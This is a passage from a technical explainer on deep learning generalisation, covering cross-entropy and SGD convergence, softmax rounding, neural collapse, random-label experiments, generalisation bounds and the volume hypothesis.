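For example, if β = 10, λ = 1 and α = 0.01, reducing the bound a thousandfold takes about 6,900 steps with one example per batch, 1,250 with 11, and 690 with very large batches. Ma and colleagues call β/λ + 1, here 11, the critical batch size. Increasing the batch size beyond this saves comparatively few steps.

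Cross-entropy with one-hot labels violates these assumptions. No finite w* brings the loss to zero, and since a strongly convex function always has a finite minimiser, the loss cannot be strongly convex either. The curvature of ln(1 + e^(−s)) falls to about e^(−s) for large s, which is 0.000045 at s = 10, so no positive α bounds it from below everywhere. When the loss falls as 1/t, reducing it a thousandfold takes about a thousand times as long as all the training so far, instead of a fixed number of steps.

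Weight decay makes the loss of a linear classifier strongly convex and gives it a finite minimiser. But the penalised losses of different examples then usually have different minimisers, so SGD's sampling noise persists at the solution. Without weight decay, each example's gradient vanishes along with its loss. Soudry and colleagues found in an experiment that SGD had much the same bias towards the maximum-margin direction as full gradient descent.

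### Checking the fit

Training software usually reports a running average of the loss, which can differ a lot from the loss of the finished model. The average includes batches from earlier in the epoch, when the weights were different. It may also include a weight penalty, altered copies of the examples, and the effects of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

Suppose ten hidden units in a two-class network each add 1 to the lead of the correct logit. The total lead is 10, and the loss is 0.000045 nats. Dropout that switches off each unit with probability ½ and doubles the outputs of the rest keeps the average lead at 10, but it occasionally switches off most of the units, which raises the average loss to 0.0031 nats, nearly 70 times as high. To check the fit, we should therefore fix the weights, turn off dropout and augmentation, and compute the plain cross-entropy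 on the original training examples.

The gap is this loss minus the entropy lower bound. Under gradient descent at a constant step size, a gap that is converging to zero should roughly halve each time the training time doubles. If it levels off instead, the cause may be weight decay, label smoothing, too small a model, or a symmetry that prevents the model from distinguishing some inputs. Growing weights do not show that the gap is converging to zero, because weights also grow under quasi-complete separation.

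When no identical inputs have conflicting labels, a low enough average loss proves that the training error is zero, because every misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2. With M mistakes among n examples, the total loss is at least M ln 2, so an average loss of ℓ implies

M ≤ nℓ/ln 2.

If ℓ is below ln 2/n, M is less than 1, so it must be zero. For 50,000 examples, the threshold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats. It corresponds to a total loss of ln 2, at which Lyu and Li's results begin to apply.

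A model can have zero training error even when its loss is well above this threshold. The CIFAR-10 network ended with a training loss of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is consistent with up to two mistakes on 50,000 photographs, but it made none. Counting the mistakes directly is more informative when the model is available, so the threshold is most useful when only the loss was recorded.

When labels conflict, we can apply the same reasoning to the gap. In the data set of eight examples, photograph A appears four times, with three cat labels and one dog label. A model that doesn't predict cat for A has a KL divergence of at least 0.131 on A. Since A makes up half the data, this adds at least 0.065 to the gap. A mistake on any of the other four photographs adds at least (ln 2)/8 = 0.087. A gap below 0.065 therefore guarantees that the model predicts the most frequent label for every photograph.

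An average can also hide an example that the model barely fits. If 49,999 examples have almost no loss and one has a loss of 0.6 nats, the average is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and passes the test. But the model gives that label a probability of only 0.55, and its logit may exceed the next highest by as little as 0.2. Computing the smallest margin over the training set would reveal this, and the examples with the lowest margins are worth inspecting because they often include wrong labels.

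### When the loss rounds to zero

A computer cannot track the loss accurately as it approaches zero. Standard software computes the softmax by subtracting the largest logit from every logit and summing the exponentials of the results. If the correct logit is the largest, it contributes exactly 1 to the sum, and the other logits together contribute a small number e^(−m). 32-bit floating-point numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so adding a positive number below 2⁻²⁴ to 1 gives exactly 1. This happens when m exceeds 24 ln 2 ≈ 16.6. The computed loss and the gradient for the correct logit are then both zero.

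Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give thresholds of 5.5 for bf16, a common 16-bit format, and 36.7 for 64-bit arithmetic. With two classes, m is the difference between the logits, but with more classes the correct logit needs a larger lead because the small contributions from the wrong logits add up. If there are ten classes and the nine wrong logits are equal, the lead must be 16.6 + ln 9 ≈ 18.8.

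Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this failure Softmax Collapse and show that it can stop learning. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, a task that can show grokking, in which test accuracy starts to rise long after the network has fitted every training label. Without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when the loss on many examples began to round to zero, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. Deliberately setting the correct class's gradient to zero had a very similar effect. When they replaced the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the networks learned the task without weight decay.

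Only the correct logit's gradient rounds to zero, however. The gradients for the wrong logits stay nonzero until m is about 88, so the weights can keep moving, but in a slightly wrong direction. Barron and colleagues show how this can destabilise Adam. While the gradients are nearly zero, Adam's running averages of their size shrink. If an example then drops back below the threshold, its gradient returns and Adam divides it by a very small number, which produces a very large step. On one arithmetic task, one such step cut test accuracy from 61 to 23 per cent.

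They leave the correct logit out of the sum, compute e^(−m) from the others, and evaluate ln(1 + e^(−m)) with a standard routine that stays accurate for tiny values. With logits of 9, −9 and −9 and the first class correct, the usual code returns a loss of zero, while the corrected code returns the true value, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ nats. On the same arithmetic task, the corrected loss let test accuracy keep rising to 85 per cent. With both weight decay and Adam's default ε, the margin m in a similar task levelled off near ln(1/ε) ≈ 18.4, so the loss still did not go to zero.

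Rounding hardly affects whether a model fits its labels. An example reaches the 32-bit threshold only if the model classifies it correctly, and the error in its loss is then at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ nats. In bf16, the error can be 0.004 nats, which is too large for measuring a small gap. Rounding affects the direction of the weights more, because the direction keeps changing at extremely small losses. In the last row of the two-example table, both examples are already past the 32-bit threshold, so the row describes exact arithmetic rather than an ordinary training run.

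### Neural collapse

Training beyond zero error also changes the features in a network's last hidden layer. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described this change in 2020 and named it neural collapse. In networks trained on standard image collections with equally large classes, the features of all training examples in a class converge towards their average. The class averages become equally far from the overall average and, measured from it, separated by equal angles. The output weights for each class line up with the direction from the overall average to that class's average, and the network comes to choose the class whose average is nearest to an example's features.

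For cats, dogs and foxes, the three averages point 120° apart in a plane. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages is −1/(K − 1), so the angle is about 96° for ten classes. No arrangement spreads K directions more widely. If v₁, …, v_K are vectors of length 1, the squared length of their sum is K plus the sum of the K(K − 1) cosines between different vectors. This squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(K − 1). We would therefore expect training that enlarges margins to produce the collapsed arrangement, if the network can place the features anywhere.

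Neural collapse is good evidence that training has gone well past zero training error, but weak evidence about test accuracy. Papyan and colleagues linked it to better generalisation and robustness, but the connection is doubtful because the argument about angles uses only the labels, not the inputs. It therefore predicts the same arrangement for a network that has memorised meaningless labels. In 2022, Like Hui, Mikhail Belkin and Preetum Nakkiran reported that the collapse often occurs on the training set but not on new examples. Complete collapse on new examples would place every new cat exactly at the cat average, which is impossible for a network that still makes mistakes. They also found cases in which longer training made the features less useful for other tasks.

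## What a perfect fit does not show: the random-label test

Two networks can both reach zero training error even though one classifies most new photographs correctly and the other does no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017, in the paper that contains the 2n + d construction, by training networks on photographs with random labels. The method comes from randomisation tests in statistics, in which a researcher destroys a relationship in the data and repeats the analysis to see what result it gives without that relationship. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, conclude that we may learn "nothing at all" about performance on new data from training performance.

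### Training on labels that mean nothing

Most of the experiments used the CIFAR-10 photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In some runs, Zhang and colleagues replaced every label with a random class, or randomised each label with probability p. In others, they changed the images by rearranging the pixels of all photographs in the same way, rearranging each photograph differently, or drawing new pixels from a Gaussian distribution. They kept the training settings they had used for the original data.

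The table gives their results without weight decay or data augmentation. Inception and Alexnet are small versions of those convolutional networks, and the other two networks are fully connected.

| Network | Weights (millions) | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Alexnet | 1.39 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
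| Three hidden layers | 1.74 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

Random labels slowed training by only a small factor. Inception began to fit images of random pixels sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because random images are further apart than photographs of the same class, which makes it easier to give them different labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, towards the 90 per cent expected from guessing. The networks had evidently learned from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

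On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels and 0.11 per cent test accuracy. With the true labels, it reached 99.53 per cent training accuracy and 59.80 per cent test accuracy. The fit to the random labels was not perfect, but Zhang and colleagues had not tuned the training for random labels.

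### What regularisers changed

A regulariser is a technique meant to limit overfitting, such as weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. Regularisers do not seem to be the main reason that networks generalise, because a network can do well on true labels without them. Inception reached 85.75 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no regularisers, compared with 89.05 per cent with weight decay and random cropping. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where all three regularisers together raised test accuracy from 59.80 to 77.84 per cent. Data augmentation alone raised it to 72.95 per cent.

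Regularisers did not reliably prevent memorisation either. Inception fitted all the random CIFAR-10 labels when trained with weight decay, and 99.93 per cent of them when trained with random cropping. On ImageNet, it fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels with both dropout and weight decay.

Alexnet was an exception, because it failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay. But on true labels, weight decay raised its test accuracy only from 76.07 to 77.36 per cent, so losing the ability to fit random labels, at least under those training settings, made little difference to how well it generalised.

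### Why the classical bounds become uninformative

The penalty that a classical bound adds to training error depends on the set of functions the network can represent and on the number of examples, but not on the labels. The bound must therefore hold for random labels too. Inception trained on random labels has a training error of zero and a test error of 0.90, so the penalty must be at least about 0.90. The same penalty applies to the true labels, where the test error is 0.14. The bound is still correct there, but it can't guarantee a test error below about 0.90.

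The penalty based on the VC dimension v grows roughly as √(v ln n/n) for n examples, so it is useless once v is as large as n. The VC dimension of large networks reaches this size, because the 2n + d construction, where d is the input dimension, fits every labelling with about two weights per example.

Rademacher complexity is even closer to the experiment. For classifiers h with outputs of ±1, it is

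E[max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ)],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This is the average agreement between random labels and the classifier that fits them best. If the only classifiers are "always +1" and "always −1", it is about 0.0036 for 50,000 examples. For a network that can fit any random labels, it is 1, and a bound that adds this to the training error is useless. One set of random labels is enough to estimate the average, because changing one of 50,000 labels changes the best agreement by at most 2/50,000. The experiments had ten classes, but Zhang and colleagues expect the same result with two.

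Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm rather than the set of functions. It is the most that replacing one training example can change the loss on any example, and it bounds the expected difference between test and training error. Suppose we relabel a training photograph from cat to dog and train again. A network that fits every label changes its prediction from cat to dog, so its error on the original example goes from 0 to 1. This is the largest change possible, so the bound is again useless. Weaker kinds of stability avoid this problem by averaging over the data, but Zhang and colleagues note that they have been difficult to use. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) still describes the bounds usually derived from stability as often vacuous or insensitive for interpolating models.

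Counting only the functions that training can reach does not make the classical bounds informative. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the same training procedure reached the functions that fit the random labels, so the smaller set is still too rich. They also stress that the experiment does not contradict the theory. A guarantee that covers every possible source of data requires a limited set of functions, but a network can do well on one source without such a guarantee.

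### Bounds for the solutions that training finds

Some newer bounds depend on properties of the trained network, such as its margin or the size of its weights. These properties can differ between true and random labels, so the random-label experiment does not rule those bounds out. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits until the correct logit led by at least 10 on 99 per cent of the training examples. As the number of examples m grew, test error fell as m^(−0.43), but two prominent bounds of this kind grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, using 16 times as many examples would reduce test error by a factor of 3.3 and increase the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6. These networks trained on one example at a time, and the bounds scaled better with m when the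 batches were larger.

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the method behind nearly all of these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training and test error for every classifier in a set at once. They took the smallest useful set, which contains only the classifiers the algorithm produces, and constructed a case in which even the bound for that set fails.

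Their example is a linear classifier with a few signal features, which determine the label, and a great many noise features, which are unrelated to it. Training takes a single gradient step, which adds up the training inputs after multiplying each by its label of ±1. With 1,000 examples and a million noise features, their formulas give these values of yf(x), which is positive when the prediction is right:

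| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise features negated | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier is wrong on only about 4 in 100,000 new examples. But if we negate the noise features of all the training examples, it gets them all wrong. The noise is symmetric around zero, so this negated data set was as likely as the original.

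A uniform bound need not hold for a small share of possible data sets, here at most a quarter. For at least half of all data sets, it therefore holds for both the original and its negated version. This means it must cover a classifier trained on the original and evaluated on the negated version. That classifier's error is nearly 0 on new data but 1 on the negated set, so the bound cannot be much below 1, even though the classifier generalises almost perfectly.

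Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label to match, the trained network misclassified all of them.

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns constructed examples, and its extension to deep networks in general is a conjecture. They also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with weight decay. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) overstates their result by describing it as a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning.

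### Objections to the counterexample

In the linear example, the classifier does far better on new data than on the negated data set. A useful guarantee only has to rule out the opposite, a test error far above the training error. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that no such counterexample can exist for a bound in that direction alone. If every classifier in the set has a test error of at most ε, none can have a test error more than ε above its training error. However, this argument assumes the low test error that we wanted to explain. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result covers only two-sided bounds, but add that existing methods prove two-sided bounds and would be hard to adapt to one-sided ones.

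*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) proposes the less circular solution of comparing training and test error only for classifiers that fit the training set perfectly. Their training error is zero, so the two directions coincide and the troublesome comparison with the negated data set is no longer needed. According to *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), this is enough in at least one noisy setting to show that the error of the smallest weights that fit the data approaches the lowest possible error, which bounds that ignore training error cannot show.

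*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) keeps the two-sided bound but applies it to a simpler substitute for the trained classifier. Two further terms account for the differences in training error and test error between the substitute and the original. In the linear example, we could form the substitute by setting all the noise weights to zero. This leaves only a few weights, so a uniform bound works well for the substitute. But uniform convergence does not show that the noise weights do little harm on new data, so we still need a separate argument for that.

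### Wilson's reply: some solutions are likelier than others

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the random-label test never required a new theory of generalisation. A model can be flexible enough to fit noise and still tend towards simple solutions when these fit the data. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that doubles with each successive power. It fits a reasonable curve to smooth data and also fits pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, a much older method than modern deep networks, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results with partly random labels. Zhang and colleagues had already fitted CIFAR-10 exactly with a kernel method, which is linear in its weights. Its test error was 46 per cent on raw pixels and 17 per cent on features from a random convolutional network.

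The theory that Wilson recommends gives every possible classifier h a prior probability P(h) before we see the data. The *countable-hypothesis bound* then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The proof starts with a single classifier h chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its error on new data exceeds its training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For each classifier, we choose t so that e^(−2nt²) equals P(h)δ. The values P(h) add up to at most 1, so the probability that at least one classifier's error exceeds its training error by its chosen t or more is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound therefore holds for every classifier, including the one that training selects.

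A computer stores weights with finite precision, so the number of possible networks is finite. Wilson bases the prior on the size of the compressed file. If a network compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

When training error is zero, we can prove a tighter version. A classifier that is wrong on a share r of new data fits n independent examples with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to P(h)δ gives a limit of 1 − (P(h)δ)^(1/n). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two bounds are:

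| Compressed size of the network | General bound | Bound for zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 bytes | 24% | 11% |
| 10,000 bytes | 74% | 67% |
| 20,800 bytes | over 100% | 90% |
| 3.3 million bytes | over 100% | 100% |

The last row is for the small Inception network, uncompressed, with 16 bits per weight. The row above it is for random labels, which take 166,000 bits, or about 20,800 bytes. Anyone with the photographs could recover the labels from a network that fits them, so such a network almost certainly cannot be compressed to much less than this size. The tighter bound is then 90 per cent, the same as the error rate of guessing. A network that fits the true labels may be much more compressible, which would lower its bound.

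*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, sets a requirement for any measure meant to explain generalisation. The measure must differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels, because only the first generalises. Compressed size can meet this requirement, unlike VC dimension and Rademacher complexity.

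*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea from a single classifier to a distribution Q over classifiers, replacing ln(1/P(h)) with the KL divergence from the prior P to Q. This helps when many settings of the weights work about equally well. Suppose a region of good settings has prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and Q is the prior restricted to that region. The KL divergence is then 100 ln 2 = 69 nats, even if each setting would take millions of bits to specify. With 50,000 examples, a standard PAC-Bayes bound adds only about 3 percentage points to the average training error.

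Informative bounds exist for real networks. Wilson cites one from 2022 that limits the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters to 16.6 per cent, with at least 95 per cent confidence. The bound applies to a network whose parameters had been compressed into a smaller space. Wilson notes that such networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that newer bounds for language models do not need compression. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) adds that PAC-Bayes penalties become meaningful at practical scale only when the prior is tuned along the training path.

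### What a short description leaves unexplained

The bound shows that a compressible network with low training error generalises, but it does not explain why training on real photographs should produce such a network. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this as the main gap. The older theory links the simplicity of a whole set of functions to generalisation without assuming that the world is simple, whereas a compression bound is tight only if simple functions fit the data. Wilson cites evidence that neural networks and real-world data both tend towards short descriptions, and he says it is an open question why this tendency seems to be stronger in larger networks.

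Simplicity also depends on the language of the description. Wilson replies that translating between programming languages takes a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. But on CIFAR-10, adding 5,000 bytes to a 1,000-byte description raises the tighter bound from 11 to 49 per cent.

Label noise is a more serious problem for interpolating classifiers. Each of the careless annotator's labels contains 0.64 nats of noise, and a network that fits all the labels has to store that noise, so ln(1/P(h)) is at least about 0.64n. The tighter bound is then at least 1 − e^(−0.64), or 47 per cent, however many examples there are. It therefore cannot be used to show that an interpolating classifier comes close to the Bayes error of 20 per cent, and PAC-Bayes does not help if Q contains only interpolating classifiers.

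The same limitation appears in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, which has no label noise. Hoeffding's inequality also limits how far training error can exceed test error. The general bound therefore has to cover the negated data set and must be close to 1 for most of the classifiers that training produces. If we remove the noise weights, the classifier has a short description and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that bounds on compressed networks may succeed because compression removes this kind of noise. Such a bound would explain why the compressed network generalises, but would only partly explain why the original does.

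### Capacity is not evidence of memorisation

The random-label test gives a lower limit on a network's capacity. Inception stored 166,000 bits in 1.65 million weights, or about 0.1 bits per weight, far below the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in transformers. The test shows that the network could have memorised the true labels in the same way, but not whether it did. A network can reach zero training error either by learning a general rule or by storing each example separately.

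Testing a particular network on new examples is a much easier way to find out how well it generalises. If nobody used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs to train or select the network, it does not depend on them, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, with no penalty for the network's size and no need to explain why it generalises. Inception's test error was 14.25 per cent, and with 95 per cent confidence, its error on further photographs from the same source is at most 1.2 percentage points higher.

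## Whether the training algorithm or the architecture selects good solutions

A network that can fit random labels can also fit the true training labels and still generalise badly. For example, it could label every training photograph correctly and all other photographs at random. Yu and colleagues prove that such bad fits exist for almost any source of data, yet training usually finds a good one. One explanation is implicit bias, meaning that gradient descent favours certain solutions, such as those with a large margin, and these tend to generalise well. The other is the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that do not. If so, almost any method of finding a fit would find a good one, and gradient descent matters mainly because it is fast.

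### Drawing weights at random

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested the volume hypothesis with *guess-and-check*, which redraws all the weights at random until the network labels every training example correctly. It computes no gradients, so it has none of gradient descent's implicit bias. The resulting networks are a random sample of the weight settings that fit the data, and their average test error shows how well a typical one generalises.

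Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network without thresholds leaves every prediction unchanged, so the settings that fit the data extend to infinity, and good and bad fits both have infinite volume in weight space. Researchers therefore draw the weights from a fixed probability distribution, such as the uniform distribution between −1 and 1, and compare the probabilities of good and bad fits.

Guess-and-check is practical only for tiny training sets. Random guessing would match 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. For 300 labels in ten classes, the chance is one in 10³⁰⁰. The odds for a random network are somewhat different, but the expected number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

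### Why a random fit can generalise

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that a randomly drawn network that fits the training labels generalises well if a small enough network could have produced those labels. They call the small network the teacher and the larger, randomly drawn one the student. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn student computes the same function as the teacher.

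Imagine drawing a long list of students before seeing any data. On average, we find one that is equivalent to the teacher after 1/p draws. This student fits every possible training set, so guess-and-check stops there if it has not stopped earlier. In effect, the procedure chooses from a list of about 1/p networks that does not depend on the data. By the reasoning behind the countable-hypothesis bound, the probability that some network on this list has an error of at least ε on new data and still fits n examples is at most about e^(−εn)/p. This becomes small once n is somewhat larger than ln(1/p)/ε. The exact theorem also allows for the random length of the list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below ε if

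n > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε.

The data requirement therefore depends on p, which can be much larger than you would expect from the student's size. Suppose each input has 20 measurements, the teacher has 3 hidden units and the student has 100. Neither network has thresholds, and every weight takes one of 16 values, including zero. A student reproduces the teacher if three of its hidden units have the same weights as the teacher's three and the other 97 have output weights of zero. This fixes 60 input weights and 100 output weights. The other 1,940 input weights can take any value, because their units do not affect the output.

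The probability p is therefore at least 16⁻¹⁶⁰, so ln(1/p) is at most 444. With 95 per cent confidence, about 9,100 examples are enough for an error below 5 per cent. If we counted all 16²¹⁰⁰ possible students instead, as a classical bound does, we would need about 116,500. Doubling the student's width raises the 9,100 to 14,600 and the 116,500 to 233,000.

Bad fits also become rare. With 20,000 examples, fits with an error of 5 per cent or more make up less than about 10⁻⁴⁰ of all fits. This holds for all but a similarly tiny share of training sets. The theorem describes typical fits, but guess-and-check is not a practical way to find one, since it might need some 10¹⁹³ draws in this example.

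The share of weight space that computes a function thus replaces the prior probability in the bound that Wilson recommends. The theorem assumes two classes, discrete weights and no wrong labels. It gives only an upper limit on the error of a random fit, so gradient descent could still do much better.

### Comparing random fits with trained networks

Chiang and colleagues found that, with few training examples, guess-and-check and another gradient-free search method reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. This suggested that the implicit bias of gradient descent was unnecessary for generalisation.

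Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the result to SGD's initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn these uniformly between −1 and 1, which produces large logits. With large logits, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero as soon as the network labels every example correctly, so SGD practically stops at the first fit it reaches.

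Peleg and Hein tested whether the training algorithm or the architecture selects good solutions. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks with SGD to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 examples, and found another 2,000 by guess-and-check. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8 per cent. With smaller, standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guess-and-check did not improve, because the scale of the weights does not affect the networks' predictions.

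SGD was also started from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted all the labels, but further training raised the test accuracy of almost every one. So in this experiment, the solutions that SGD tended to reach were only a small share of all the networks that fit the labels.

Widening the networks improved test accuracy with SGD, but accuracy with guess-and-check stayed about the same. Adding layers worsened the guess-and-check results and either worsened SGD's results or left them unchanged. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent and the harm from depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

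Chiang and colleagues concluded that good solutions occupy more of the space in wider networks. They compared networks with similar losses, after dividing the logits by a product of the layers' weight norms to remove the effect of scale. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope they found in the network's output, the trend reversed. The average accuracy of all random fits is better evidence because it does not depend on either choice.

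*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network in which the layers are matrices multiplied together. It proves that the volume hypothesis fails in this model when the width is large but holds when the depth is large. The width result supports Peleg and Hein, but the depth result is the opposite of what they saw with small training sets.

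### Estimating the density of solutions

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while experiments with much more data had supported the volume hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 examples from two ten-class datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

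Guess-and-check could not handle even 300 examples, so they estimated the number of good and bad fits with the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, which makes the number of possible networks finite. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. The algorithm estimates g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, up to a common factor.

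It begins with equal estimates for every combination and then repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few weights of the current network, typically between three and nine, and compute the new accuracies.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
3. Multiply the estimate g for the resulting combination by a factor f, which is initially e ≈ 2.718.

Without the second step, the search would spend nearly all its time on the most common combinations. The third step raises their estimates, which makes moves towards them less likely, until the search visits all combinations about equally often. If one combination contains a thousand times as many networks as another, the search visits both equally often only when the larger one's estimate is about a thousand times as large. The algorithm then replaces f by its square root and repeats the process to refine the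 estimates.

Pakman and colleagues ran several searches in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy. They considered only networks that made at most five training mistakes and whose test accuracy fell within a ten-point window around the most common value. The longest run took 645 hours. Among the networks with no training mistakes, one test accuracy was by far the most common, so a network picked at random from this group would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it.

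The table gives this accuracy first, then the averages for training on the full data set at each step (GD) and on small batches (SGD). All figures are percentages.

| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
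| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

The average advantage of gradient training falls from 25 percentage points with 30 examples to 12 with 300 and 10 with 600. The advantage shrinks in all 12 comparisons between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, it shrinks in eight and grows in four, but the increases are no larger than the variation between training runs. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the typical fit approaches the trained network as the data grow.

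The support for this conclusion depends partly on how we measure the advantage. On MNIST with the base network and GD, the random fit makes 1.7 times as many test errors as the trained network at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. This ratio also rises for the other two networks on MNIST, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The difference in accuracy shrinks in the table, but gradient training is still at least five points ahead in every comparison with 600 examples.

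Networks with weights of ±1 are also unusual, and training them requires modified gradient descent. Unlike Peleg and Hein, Pakman and colleagues found that random fits generally improved with width. They attribute the difference to the particular networks and data used.

They also argue that the volume hypothesis follows from the more basic fact that random weights tend to produce simple functions. Whether a large region of weight space generalises well depends on the true labels. If the labels followed a complicated rule, the simple functions that fit the training set could all be wrong about new examples.

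### When the typical fit is poor

Linear classifiers are simple enough that this question can be answered exactly. In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime* (2021), Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney argued that most linear classifiers that fit the training data also do well on new data. In *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026), Chen and El Alaoui show that this argument rests on the unstated assumption that the separation between the classes grows with the number of features. If the separation stays fixed and there are few examples per feature, extremely few of the classifiers that fit the training data do well on new data.

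For two kinds of data, as the numbers of examples and features grow in a fixed, small ratio, all but an exponentially small share of the classifiers that fit the training data have nearly the same test error. In the first kind, each class is a Gaussian cloud around its own centre. In the second, the features are Gaussian and the label follows a logistic model.

For example, suppose there are 3,000 features and 200 examples, and the centres of the two clouds are two standard deviations apart. If we knew the centres, we could classify new examples with an error of 16 per cent. According to Chen and El Alaoui's formulas, a typical linear classifier that fits the training data does barely better than guessing, with an error of about 48 per cent. Gradient descent's first step from zero weights is in the direction of the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of ±1. A classifier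 with weights in this direction almost always fits all 200 labels, and its test error is about 40 per cent.

In simulations with 3,000 features, Chen and El Alaoui found that full training by gradient descent also beat the typical fit at every number of examples they tested. They expect the advantage to vanish as the number of examples per feature grows, because the classifiers that still fit the data become more alike. This agrees with the general trend Pakman and colleagues report.

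These results are compatible with the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues. Their large student can reproduce a small teacher in many ways because most of the student's weights do not matter. In a linear classifier, every direction of the weights gives a different function, so no weights are redundant and the teacher is as large as the student. The theorem then requires more examples than weights, but here there are 15 times as many weights as examples.

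### Random fits with continuous weights

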